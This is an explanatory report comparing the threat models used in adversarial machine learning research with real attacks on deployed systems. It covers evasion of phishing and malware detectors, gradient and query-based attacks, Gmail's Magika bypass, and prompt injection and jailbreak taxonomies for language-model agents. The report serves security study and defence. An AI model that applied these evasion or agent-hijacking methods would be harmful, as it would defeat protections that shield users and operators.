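# Do real attacks on deployed machine learning systems match the threat models researchers study?

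## What a threat model says, and where a machine learning system can be attacked

Machine learning fits a program to examples instead of having a programmer write out the rules. Machine learning systems filter spam, detect malware and recognise faces, and large language models answer questions and write code. In each case somebody has a reason to want the system to fail, and adversarial machine learning studies how they could make it fail. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to around 2004, when researchers showed that spammers could get a message past a simple filter by changing a few well-chosen words. A decade later, others found that changes to an image too small for a person to see could make a neural network mislabel it, and the field grew quickly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards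 agency NIST, counts more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

Security researchers use a threat model to describe a hypothetical attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy against a given system. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) points out that whether such an attacker exists is a separate question. This report examines that question.

### One web page, from collection to warning

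A model is a mathematical function, fitted to data, that turns numbers into a score, a label or text. An ML system is the whole product, including data collection, preprocessing, the model, rules, servers, tools and human review. Google Chrome's filter against phishing pages (fakes that copy a bank or a shop to steal passwords) is a good example because two research teams have studied its internals.

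*Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues) reports that Google trained its phishing model on its own servers, using roughly ten million web addresses from the previous three months. Google capped each domain at 150 addresses a week so that no single site could sway the result. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) describes the later steps, based on Chrome's source code from 2019 to 2023. The browser periodically downloads two models, one for a page's text and structure and one for its appearance, along with a threshold for each. When a user opens a page that is not yet on a blocklist, the browser turns it into features, which are numbers that describe the page, such as whether its address is a bare string of digits or which words appear. The models turn these features into scores. The browser then applies an ordinary programmed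 rule. If either score reaches its threshold, it shows a warning and reports the page to Google. Google's servers run a second check, which outsiders cannot see, and a page that fails it goes on the blocklist that protects other people's browsers.

The same skeleton fits most deployed systems:

```
Building:  collected data → training → model
In use:    input → preprocessing → model → rules → action
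```

The model is one part of that chain, and an attacker may never need to target it. Pourmohamad and colleagues got pages past Chrome's filter by adding an excessive number of page elements, which takes no knowledge of the model. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed products with millions of users, and report in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that the weak point was often the hand-written logic that combined several models' outputs. More accurate models would not have fixed it. Other parts of the chain can also help the defender by stopping inputs before they reach a model. Facebook, for example, screens out automated accounts before its content classifiers run.

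A product built on a language model has the same stages with different contents. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. Software combines it with the user's request, and often with documents or web pages that it fetches for that request, and passes everything to the model as one long text. The model's output may go to a screen or into another program. An agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a browser, a shell or a payment account. Its output triggers an action, and the result returns to the model as further input. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these products' security problems to a design in which instructions and data reach the model through the same channel.

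### Where the attacks enter

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the data a model trains on or later retrieves to change its behaviour. Google's cap per domain makes this harder. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that a chosen trigger sets off. For example, a road-sign classifier might work normally except when a stop sign carries a particular mark. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning data or by publishing a trained model that already contains one. Publishing such a model is also a supply-chain compromise, which means tampering with the outside software, model files, data or services a company uses to build its system. Such a compromise can affect any stage in the diagram.

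In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model handles it wrongly. An input altered in this way, often imperceptibly, is called an adversarial example. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) prefer to reserve "evasion" for the goal of getting past a detector by any means, since a spammer who poisons a filter wants the same thing as one who rewrites a message. Researchers still usually use the word in the narrower sense.

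Model extraction and membership inference attacks send inputs to a model and record its answers. Extraction copies the model's behaviour or parameters, and is called distillation when someone trains a new model on those answers. Membership inference finds out whether a given record was in the training data, which can itself be sensitive if, for example, the data came from patients with a rare disease. Training lowers a model's error on the records it trains on, so one common method is to measure the error on the given record and guess that it was in the training data if the error is below a set level.

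Prompt injection, an attack particular to language models, uses text that the model treats as an instruction although its operator meant it as data. The injection is direct when the user types it, and indirect when it arrives in a page, file or message that the model reads on the user's behalf. In a chatbot the damage may be limited to a bad answer, but an agent may carry out the instruction.

### The four parts of a threat model

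Take the owner of a fake bank page who wants it to survive Chrome's filter.

The goal is what the attacker wants to happen, which here is for the page to load without a warning. Biggio and Roli sort goals by the property they violate. This one violates integrity, because the page gets through while the system otherwise runs as usual. An attack on availability degrades the system for its legitimate users, and an attack on privacy extracts secrets about the model, its data or the people in that data. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, where the attacker wants the model to do something its owner has tried to prevent.

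Knowledge covers what the attacker can find out. Biggio and Roli list the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the fitted parameters. The phisher's only useful knowledge might be that Chrome's filter tends to let through pages without a login form, a gap that Pourmohamad and colleagues confirmed by experiment. An attacker who knows the model's internals is called white-box and one who sees only its outputs is called black-box, but papers use these labels inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper whose white-box attacker knows the training data and another whose white-box attacker does not, as well as a black-box attacker who has ready-made models for the same task.

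An attacker's capabilities are what they can alter, as distinct from what they know. The phisher can rewrite every line of the fake page, provided it still looks like the bank's, but cannot change Google's training data. Research often treats knowledge and capabilities as either present or absent, according to *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), whereas in practice they vary in degree. The clearest case is the query budget, the number of inputs an attacker can submit to a model before cost or detection stops the attack.

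Strategy is the method that turns the other three into an attack. The phisher's strategy might be to crop the bank's logo until software can no longer recognise it. Biggio and Roli define strategy as an optimisation problem in which the attacker uses what they know to find the change, among those they can make, that best achieves the goal. This definition is convenient for research because it gives every attack a best version that researchers can compute, although a phisher can succeed with a less effective one.

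### A gradient-based attack by hand

A gradient-based attack calculates how the model's output changes with each input feature and moves the input accordingly. Three features are enough to show it. Suppose a toy phishing filter measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of a page is login form (*a*), how long its domain has existed (*b*) and how many of its links lead to other sites (*c*). Its weights are 1, −2 and 0.5, its bias (a fixed amount added to every score) is −0.2, and it flags any page that scores above zero:

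score = *a* − 2*b* + 0.5*c* − 0.2

The fake bank page has the features (0.6, 0.2, 0.4). Its score is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the filter flags it.

The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes with each feature, which for a weighted sum like this one is the feature's weight. To push the score down, the attacker moves each feature by 0.1 against the sign of its weight, so *a* falls to 0.5, *b* rises to 0.3 and *c* falls to 0.3. The new score is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.15, and the page passes.

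The score fell by 0.35, which is the step size times the sum of the weights' sizes, 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 0.5). Goodfellow and colleagues, quoted in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), wrote this as ε*mn*, the step size times the average weight size times the number of features. Because the change grows with the number of features, a step of 0.0001 would move the score just as far if there were 3,000 features of the same average weight. This is how an image with thousands of pixels can change its label while looking the same. In a neural network the gradient differs from one input to the next, but a standard procedure computes it efficiently. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) applied the same signed step to such networks, and one network got 89.4% of the altered inputs wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

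A criminal does not have to keep the change small. Researchers looked for the smallest change that works because they were studying how unstable neural networks are, and Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that an attacker would do the same. A phisher who can change each feature by 0.2 would lower the score to −0.5, more than enough to avoid detection.

The attacker had to know the three features and the sign of each weight. The sizes of the weights and the bias matter only for telling whether a step of 0.1 is enough. A filter that runs on the user's own machine may expose all of this. Liang and colleagues extracted it from Chrome's filter, which at the time added up 2,130 weighted rules and, in effect, flagged a page when the sum was zero or more. Google had scrambled the names of the 1,009 features, but the team recovered 815 of them within about a dozen hours by scrambling guesses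 and comparing the results. They then added features that lowered the score and removed ones that raised it, and could get all 100 of the real phishing pages they tried past the filter.

When the filter runs on a server, the attacker has to query it. If it returns exact scores, four queries are enough for the toy example: one for the original page, then one for each feature with only that feature changed. Real models take more, though Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. An attacker can also train a substitute model on similar data, attack that, and hope the same attack works on the real filter. Querying doesn't help much against what Apruzzese and colleagues call an invisible system, where the person affected may not learn whether anything happened, or when, or why.

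Feature *b* is the age of the domain, which an attacker can't change by editing the page. If the attacker can change only *a* and *c*, the score drops to 0.05 and the filter still flags the page. Researchers describe this as the gap between feature space, the numbers a model receives, and problem space, the actual page or program. According to *PhishLang* (2024), attackers prefer to change the page because changing the numbers directly requires access to the detector's internal processing, which is hard to get. The effect of changing the page can be modest. When Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan tested phishing detectors with realistic changes in *SpacePhish* (2022), performance dropped by 3 to 10%, and some detectors withstood the most realistic attacks.

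### What counts as a match

A real attack matches a threat model when the two agree on the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy, and on the part of the system attacked. The fifth point is there because the usual four, as Apruzzese and colleagues complain, normally describe an attacker's relation to the model alone. Agreement can be partial. The same team went through phishing pages that had confused a commercial detector, and set beside the hand-worked attack those pages come out like this:

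| | Hand-worked attack | Phishers who confused the detector | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A fake page gets past the filter | The same | Yes |
| Knowledge | Features, signs of the weights, threshold | Probably little: the product hides its code and its scores | No |
| Capabilities | Moves each feature directly | Edit the page | In part |
| Strategy | Follows the gradient | Crop, blur or stretch logos, or leave them out | No |
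| Part attacked | The scoring model | Often the step that reads text from the page's image | No |

The "no" beside strategy is a judgement, because, as Apruzzese and colleagues concede, only the attacker could say for certain how a given page was made. Most evidence about attacks in the wild, meaning attacks by real parties on systems in use, has the same limitation. Defenders' logs and incident databases (public collections of reported AI failures, harms or attacks) can usually show what an attacker wanted and what broke, but what the attacker knew is mostly guesswork.

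If a studied threat model matches real attacks only in the attacker's goal, a defender can learn from it what to protect but little about how to protect it. Evtimov and colleagues say that the known defences against small input changes provide no guarantee against the attacks most likely to hit deployed systems.

A case from malware detection supports the other side, though. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector for malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive evasion attempt succeeded for only 0.025% of the files. They attributed this to the model's complexity. Biggio and Roli's group then developed a gradient attack for models of that kind, and when Šrndić and Laskov tried it on PDF detectors, they found that the complexity gave no protection.

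## What published research assumes about attackers

Published research rarely considers attackers like the phisher who crops a logo. Apruzzese and colleagues read all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that the four leading computer security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 52% dealt with evasion, 89% considered only deep learning (neural networks), and 63% ran their experiments on images. Only 5% covered malware, phishing or network intrusion, where criminals were already trying to get past detectors. One paper in five tested a real ML system, and 27% never mentioned costs.

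These figures are dated, since the newest of the papers is five years old. They also come from a team that argued research had drifted away from practice, though it said no single paper was wrong to work this way.

Of the 88 papers, 24 were on defences, and most of these assumed by default that the attacker knew everything about the system. Papers on attacks had begun to limit the attacker, for example to a small number of queries. One team's attacker had to disturb live network traffic without knowing what the next packets would contain. Another team made real self-driving cars stop by showing them a flat figure of a person. The cars were designed to give priority to anything shaped like a human, so they behaved as intended.

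More than half the papers (57%) tried to measure the resources an attack takes, but they often left out human labour and relied on measures such as the number of queries. Query counts can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to alter ten phishing pages so that they got past seven detectors, the winners needed only 320 queries, but they were two people and finished on day 42, having spent part of that time watching their rivals. The third-placed contestant used 608 queries, worked alone and finished in 12 days.

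### From images to language models and agents

The literature has since moved to language models. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks audited 932 papers from 2023 to the first half of 2026. They used a language model to extract the attacks that each paper mentioned, merged duplicates into 2,521 distinct attacks, and sorted these into 507 types, 106 of which they added from their own threat modelling. They then placed every type on a grid by the attacker's aim and the defence that the attack gets around. An attack can override the operator's instructions, persuade the model, disguise a request so that filters miss it, hide it in an image or sound, arrive by indirect injection, or work on the model's internals.

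Each cell shows the number of attack types. Bold means that at least one public benchmark (a standard set of tests) covers some or all of the cell.

| Attacker's aim | Instructions | Persuasion | Disguise | Image or sound | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get past safety training | **78** | **108** | **125** | **53** | 0 | 13 |
| Hijack the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | **45** | 0 |
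| Take information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | **0** | 13 |
| Disrupt the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The top row is mostly jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaking's share of distinct attacks fell from 92% in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, while hijacking rose from 5% to 16%. Benchmarks only partly reflect this shift. HarmBench covers four cells in the top row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test agents, both cover the same two cells lower down. Three other benchmarks cover no additional cells, so at least 18 of the 24 cells have no standard test. These include the whole bottom row, although one published attack there made a model use 46 times as many tokens (the pieces of text it processes), which the operator would have to pay for.

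The count of 18 empty cells depends on how the team drew the grid. For example, the table lists no type of attack that takes information through indirect injection, yet two benchmarks test for it. The team probably filed such attacks under hijacking. The benchmarks cover about 80% of attack types, because they test the cells that contain the most types. The gap under model internals matters less to a company that hosts its own model, since some of those attacks, such as steering the model's internal activations, need access that customers don't have. The missing tests for disruption look more serious, because many of those attacks require only the ability to send text.

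The 932 papers came from a database that had no published selection criteria and held only 8 of the 26 relevant papers cited by an independent survey. Iyer and colleagues found that their taxonomy still covered the techniques from the other 18, through papers that cited them.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies on agents and looks closely at 22 that ran an attack and released code, prompts or data. Of these, 13 assume a black-box attacker, five assume a white-box one, and four assume partial knowledge in at least some tests. The black-box assumption is much closer to an outsider's position than the all-knowing attacker of the older defence papers, but it describes only what the attacker knows. In one of the 13 studies, the attacker can intercept and rewrite messages between agents, which few outsiders could do.

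Of the 22 studies Baek and colleagues selected, 16 tested an agent working alone and seven tested a defence. Some count a changed answer as a successful attack, while others count only a completed action, such as an unauthorised change to an outside system. Baek and colleagues warn that the gaps they found describe these studies and not the whole field.

Many tests happen away from real products. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews work on agents that search the web over many rounds and write a report. Of these works, 55.9% used simulated or offline pages and 32.4% used the real web. None had carried out a poisoning attack from start to finish on a commercial product of this kind.

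Some papers now describe their attacker precisely. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the stronger attacker knows a defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, has no access to its weights or gradients, and gets up to ten rounds of queries. That description is easier to compare with a real intruder than the label "black-box", which is hard to compare with anyone. Research on tabular data, such as customer records, is less careful. The 53 studies reviewed in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) consistently report how well an attack works, but give uneven attention to whether anyone could carry it out.

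### More attacks than defences

The literature also contains more papers on attacks than on defences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the works that 16 review papers cite and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to one. In 15 other surveys, the average ratio of attack to defence papers was 2.15. The imbalance is largest at security venues, with 189 attack papers to 90 on defence, while AI venues are close to even at 332 to 297. The overall ratio depends a lot on which reviews are included. One on black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while one on mathematically guaranteed robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers.

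Zhang's explanation bears on threat models because an attack paper needs to succeed only once, under conditions its authors choose, whereas reviewers expect a defence to hold up against every attack. For example, when several parties train a model together without sharing their data, a gradient inversion attack reconstructs the data from the updates they exchange. It works best when each update comes from a single training example. A literature full of results obtained under such favourable conditions can make a threat look worse than it is in practice.

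The ratio could have innocent explanations. Researchers may need to identify threats before they can defend against them, and companies rarely publish their defences. Zhang accepts some of this but points out that the gap widened between 2017 and 2022, when the field was no longer new.

### Why researchers assume a strong attacker

Random testing misses rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, while an attacker would go looking for it. If a researcher with every advantage searches hard and finds nothing, that is much better evidence of safety than passing random tests. This holds even if no real attacker exists. Carlini and colleagues doubt that criminals have much to gain from making self-driving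 cars misread road signs, but still see value in measuring a car's worst case.

Researchers also distrust secrecy. Kerckhoffs' principle (1883) holds that a security mechanism should stay safe even when the enemy knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. The design of a defence is usually hard to replace and can be extracted through queries. Chrome's scrambled feature names show how little protection such secrecy can give. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore requires any compelling threat model to assume, at a minimum, that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query it.

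This caution comes from experience with early defences, some of which worked only by spoiling the gradient that attackers normally use to find inputs that fool the model. Those inputs still existed, and attackers could find them by querying the model or following a different gradient. By July 2018, three papers had together shown that 18 published defences were weaker than first reported. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) also reports far more damaging attacks on defences suspected of only making their weaknesses harder for the test to find. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) extends the point to language models and argues that nobody should call a defence robust after testing it only on a fixed list of attacks.

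Strong, simple assumptions also make results repeatable. If a paper uses a public model and states how much each pixel may change, another team can rerun the test and compare numbers. This is harder with commercial agents, because the models are proprietary and their interfaces keep changing. Carlini and colleagues add that without a stated threat model, no experiment can contradict claims about a defence. They admit that limiting attackers to small changes does not match real threats well, but argue that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too.

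Even Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may assume attackers have perfect knowledge. They object to treating the results as a guide to what companies should spend money on.

### Rules that few attackers follow

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned the assumption that attackers can make only small changes to an input. They found what they called the standard rules in well over fifty papers on defences. Under these rules, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may alter it only within a small mathematical distance. The team looked for a real product whose attacker would need a change no human could notice, and found none.

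Real attackers had more freedom than researchers assumed. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will accept a worse picture to keep the stream up. A spammer can write a message from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with face recognition can show the camera anything. Researchers often cited altered stop signs as a danger to self-driving cars, but a vandal can reliably defeat a stop sign by knocking it over or putting a bag on it, without knowing anything about machine learning.

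They also tested the best available defence for recognising handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within the permitted pixel changes, against changes outside that limit. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit readable, the defence misclassified every image. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well, and typically took six queries and required no knowledge of the model.

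A defence that withstands the worst case, an attacker who knows everything, is certain to withstand one who knows nothing only if both can make the same changes. The standard rules gave the attacker more knowledge than most real attackers have, but much less freedom to change the input. Although a model that fails such a test is fragile, one that passes may still be fooled by changes the rules exclude, such as marks drawn with a marker pen.

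The team also describes an attack in which the attacker sends unmodified, ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences made this attack easier by raising the error rate on ordinary inputs. Ian Goodfellow, an author of both this paper and Carlini's, disagreed with his co-authors here. He argued that security depends on whether an attacker can easily find and repeat errors, rather than on how many there are. Gradient attacks find them almost every time on an undefended model. He wanted defenders to weigh errors on ordinary inputs against errors under attack according to how often they expect an attack. In one comparison, a hardened model beat an ordinary one only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

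Gilmer and colleagues recommended starting from something attackers already do. Their example was an earlier spam filter designed to handle the deliberate misspellings spammers were using at the time. The criticism that research assumes attackers make only tiny changes to inputs mostly doesn't apply to studies of prompt injection, since the attacker can usually write any text.

### What a count of papers cannot show

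None of these counts can predict whether criminals will use an attack that researchers have studied. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) filtered the literature down to just over 10,000 papers that might concern adversarial examples. Yet *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) described a "striking absence of documented cases" in which malicious actors had used gradient-based adversarial examples to harm a production system. Undocumented cases may exist, but the attackers known to have fooled vision systems mostly used crude methods such as wearing a mask.

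Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that criminals adopt a technique when it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, takes little skill or gets past existing defences. A paper can show that a technique works without showing that it meets any of these conditions. For example, language models could write convincing phishing emails by the end of 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. Another group recorded a sudden drop that year and attributed it to the closure of a free domain name service. Writing emails may never have been what limited phishing, although Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow that adoption may simply be slow.

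A count can also understate a threat. Hijacking made up only 5% of the distinct attacks that Iyer and colleagues found for the second half of 2023. That low share probably reflects how few agents there were to study more than how useful the attack would become once companies connected language models to email and payment accounts.

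## Experiments that attack live products

Unlike a count of papers, an experiment on a live product can show whether an attack works there, and what access, how many inputs and what skill it took. This does not establish that any criminal has a reason to make that effort.

### Thirteen bytes and Gmail's malware filter

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tried to send malware through Gmail. They worked at Google and Google DeepMind and had Gmail's permission.

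Gmail first compares an attachment with known malware. Running every scanner on every file would be too slow, so if nothing matches, software identifies the file's type and sends it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs. One of the tools that identifies file types is a neural network called Magika. If an attacker can make Magika mistake a malicious PDF for something else, the file goes to the wrong scanner, and the attacker doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner.

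Google had published Magika, including its trained parameters. The team guessed that Gmail ran the same version, sent several files through Gmail, and found that the results matched those from the public copy. Anyone who downloaded Magika therefore had white-box access to a model in production.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the start, middle and end. The team adapted a gradient method developed for attacks on language models. It finds the bytes that most influence Magika's answer, tries new values for them, keeps the most effective change and repeats. When the team could change any byte, five were enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of 1,130 test files, which covered 113 types.

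Changes like these can break a file, so the team altered only bytes that other programs ignore, such as comments in a PDF or file names inside a ZIP archive. This took detailed knowledge of each format. On seven common formats, changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases, and with no limit on the number of bytes, the attack always worked.

That 90% is the success rate against Magika alone. Gmail also blocks any file ending in .exe and appears to send any file ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's output. To test the whole attack, the team took a real malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs missed, removed the .pdf ending, and altered the file to fool older type-detection tools as well as Magika. Gmail delivered it to a second account the team controlled. The file still opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to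 persuade the victim to restore the ending. The team demonstrated this only once, so nobody knows how often the whole attack would work.

The team then looked for a fix and found that the obvious ones were weak:

- Retraining Magika privately with different random settings cut the success rate at ten bytes from 90% to 35%. Attackers could recover most of the loss by training several copies of their own and looking for changes that fooled all of them.
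- Hiding which parts of the file the model reads also helped, until the attacker trained enough copies with different guesses. The success rate then rose above 90% again.
- Training the model on attacked files lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed ten bytes, and to below 90% when they changed 15.

Google eventually deployed a version that uses a secret key and one round of a standard encryption method to scramble the input before the model processes it. An attacker who trained 512 copies of the model with other keys succeeded only 20% of the time, even after changing 50 bytes. The design follows Kerckhoffs' principle, because the method is public and the only secret is a key that Google can replace.

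The improvement may be smaller in practice, because a criminal has no reason to change only 50 bytes. In most common binary formats, an attacker can free up more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes without affecting what the file does. Nasr and colleagues concede that large changes, even random ones, can still fool the new model. They also point out that an attacker doesn't need gradients and could instead try random bytes and keep whatever works.

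### Attacking a copy when the original is secret

Most companies do not publish the models they use. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tried to test the models of large technology companies by attacking a substitute model. But they did not know what data the companies had used, how much of it belonged to each category, or what kind of model the companies had trained.

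They therefore built a testbed in which they could vary all three. It had three image tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, with one set of pictures from Google's search engine and another from Bing's. Over about 13,000 tests, attacks were much less effective when the attacker's data, balance of categories or model design differed from the victim's. Simple changes to the image were an effective alternative. These tasks are a poor guide to how large the loss would be for a security product, but the Gmail study also found a large loss. There, the attack lost more than half of its success even when it used a single substitute of the same design, trained on similar data.

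Some attacks on live services don't require a copy of the target model. Alecci and colleagues cite one that disrupted language services run by several large companies by inserting invisible characters into text. Researchers who attack a service from outside often cannot tell which part failed. Apruzzese and colleagues note that when altered characters made Google Translate produce wrong translations, nobody outside Google could tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the software that prepared the text.

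### What a gradient costs in queries

An attacker with no copy can estimate the gradient from the model's scores, as with the toy phishing filter in the first section. The two-sided method nudges one input value up, then down, and divides the difference between the two scores by the distance between the two inputs. This takes two queries for every value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel:

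```
224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values
150,528 × 2   = 301,056 queries
```

That gives the attacker one gradient, and an attack usually takes many steps, each needing a new gradient. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels, one gradient takes 536,406 queries, according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). Nudging each value in only one direction roughly halves this, to 268,204 queries, according to *Prior Convictions* (2018). One early attack used shortcuts and still averaged more than two million queries per image on a standard collection of photographs, according to *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019).

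Later methods use fewer queries by changing all the features slightly at once in a random direction. The toy filter had weights of 1, −2 and 0.5. The attacker first raises *a* and *c* while lowering *b*, then does the reverse. The score changes at a rate of 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5, and multiplying the direction (1, −1, 1) by this rate gives (3.5, −3.5, 3.5). Next the attacker raises all three features, then lowers all three. The rate is 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, which gives (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5). The average of the two results is (1.5, −2, 1.5). Two of the sizes are wrong, but all the signs are right, and the attack in the first section used only the signs. This took four queries instead of six.

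With 150,528 values, the reduction in queries is far greater, because the attacker decides how many directions to test. At 50 directions, each step takes 100 queries, so a 20-step attack would take 2,000. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* describes a method that needs only two queries per step. Attacks need more queries when the model returns a label without a score. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports that such attacks typically needed up to a million queries per image. Methods have improved since then, and Vassilev and colleagues' figure of fewer than 1,000 queries is a better guide to how many are needed now.

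Rate limits matter most for attacks that need many queries. If a service allowed 1,000 queries a day per account, estimating one two-sided gradient would take about ten months, while the 2,000-query attack would take two days. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), a paper about copying models, lists three ways an attacker can get more queries: getting around the limits, paying for a higher tier, and spreading queries over several accounts. With a hundred accounts, the gradient estimate would take about three days.

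Facebook's defences make it hard to attack its models by estimating gradients from queries. The first layer blocks the rapid automated queries that these attacks depend on. Posting requires an account, and a second layer looks for fake and stolen ones. An account that looks suspicious, but not enough to block, may get a lower rate limit. Facebook does not normally reveal which layer stopped a post, and the same post can get different responses at different times. Estimating a gradient depends on comparing exact scores for two nearly identical inputs, so an attacker on Facebook gets very little useful information, however many queries they send.

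### The phishing contest: queries against working time

The 2021 phishing contest removed most of these obstacles. Contestants had to change the code of ten phishing pages without changing how the pages looked. They couldn't see the code of the seven detectors, but they could submit as many versions as they liked, and each detector returned a probability that the page was phishing. A page earned a point for each detector that returned a probability below 0.1, so a perfect score was 70. Four teams scored 70, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they had made.

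| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission | How they worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 | Two scientists at the security company Kaspersky, expert edits |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 | Expert edits |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 | One person, expert edits |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 | Probably automated |

The winning pair may have spent up to 84 person-days on their 320 queries, while the third contestant spent at most 12 person-days, but nobody recorded the hours worked.

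The low query counts also depended on a public leaderboard. From day 12, everyone knew that the score to beat was 608 queries. The eventual winners made their second submission seven hours after the runners-up had finished with 343, and all nine of its pages got past every detector. The winners later said they had considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw how few the leader had used. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt the timing in this account, because the winners had already made a submission on day 31. They think neither of the top two teams would have used so few queries without the third contestant's example.

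The fourth team used 16 times as many queries as the third, but probably much less human effort. Automation may be the easiest method for a criminal who can send queries without charge or monitoring, but editing by hand is better if each query risks a ban. The contest doesn't show which method criminals would choose, because its rules rewarded low query counts. It also gave contestants more feedback than attackers normally get. To test a page against the commercial phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, an attacker would have to subscribe to the product, open the page and wait to see whether it reached a blocklist.

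A malware contest the year before shows that a successful attack can be simple. Contestants first built detectors that had to catch at least 90% of malware and flag at most 1% of harmless files. Attackers then received 50 malicious Windows programs and could query the detectors. The best detector included a layer meant to catch attackers who query repeatedly, and it stopped 77% of the malware that attackers submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 programs past every detector by hiding each one inside another program.

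### The dispute over network intrusion detection

Network intrusion detection systems watch traffic for signs of an attack. Those that use machine learning turn each connection into features, such as packet sizes and delays, and a model labels it normal or malicious. Researchers disagree about whether an outsider could evade such a model in practice. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) argues that evasion is still achievable. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) reviews attacks published since 2022 and concludes that it is still impractical.

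Their main argument is that attackers get no feedback. The system sends its alerts to the network's administrators, so an outsider sees neither a score nor a decision. An intruder who could read the alerts would already have so much control that simple trial and error would be enough. Traffic is also harder to alter than a picture, because some features depend on the target's replies, which the attacker does not control, and the receiving computer discards packets with faulty headers. *PLAA* (2026) also argues that obeying the network's rules matters more than staying close to the original traffic.

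elShehaby and Matrawy identify three attacks that come closest to being practical, and find a problem with each. One adds random padding to packets without any feedback, which can make them easier to detect. Another guesses the verdict from signs such as response times, which also vary with how busy the network is. The third trains a substitute model, but assumes that the attacker has half of the target's training data.

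They also tested what happens when the operator retrains the model every day. The attacker had full knowledge of three detectors, and same-day attacks severely reduced their accuracy. When the attacker used gradients that were one day old, all three detectors were back above 90% accuracy. The pair built these detectors themselves and tested them on a few days of traffic from a public 2018 collection, so the result may not hold for commercial systems.

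*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get feedback from detectors that sit directly in the path of the traffic and drop whatever they flag. An attacker can send a harmless probe with the same packet sizes and delays as the real attack. If the computer on the other side replies, the probe got through.

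Their program first spent about 75 hours learning what normal traffic looks like from more than a million recorded connections. It then changed delays and inserted dummy packets, learning only from whether the traffic was passed or blocked, and typically finished in about an hour. It got past six detectors with a success rate of over 96%. When its probes against one detector were limited, it reached on average 36% of its final success rate after 200 probes, 70% after 500 and 89% after 1,000. A thousand probes is about what a busy data-centre server handles in two seconds, so the probes might go unnoticed.

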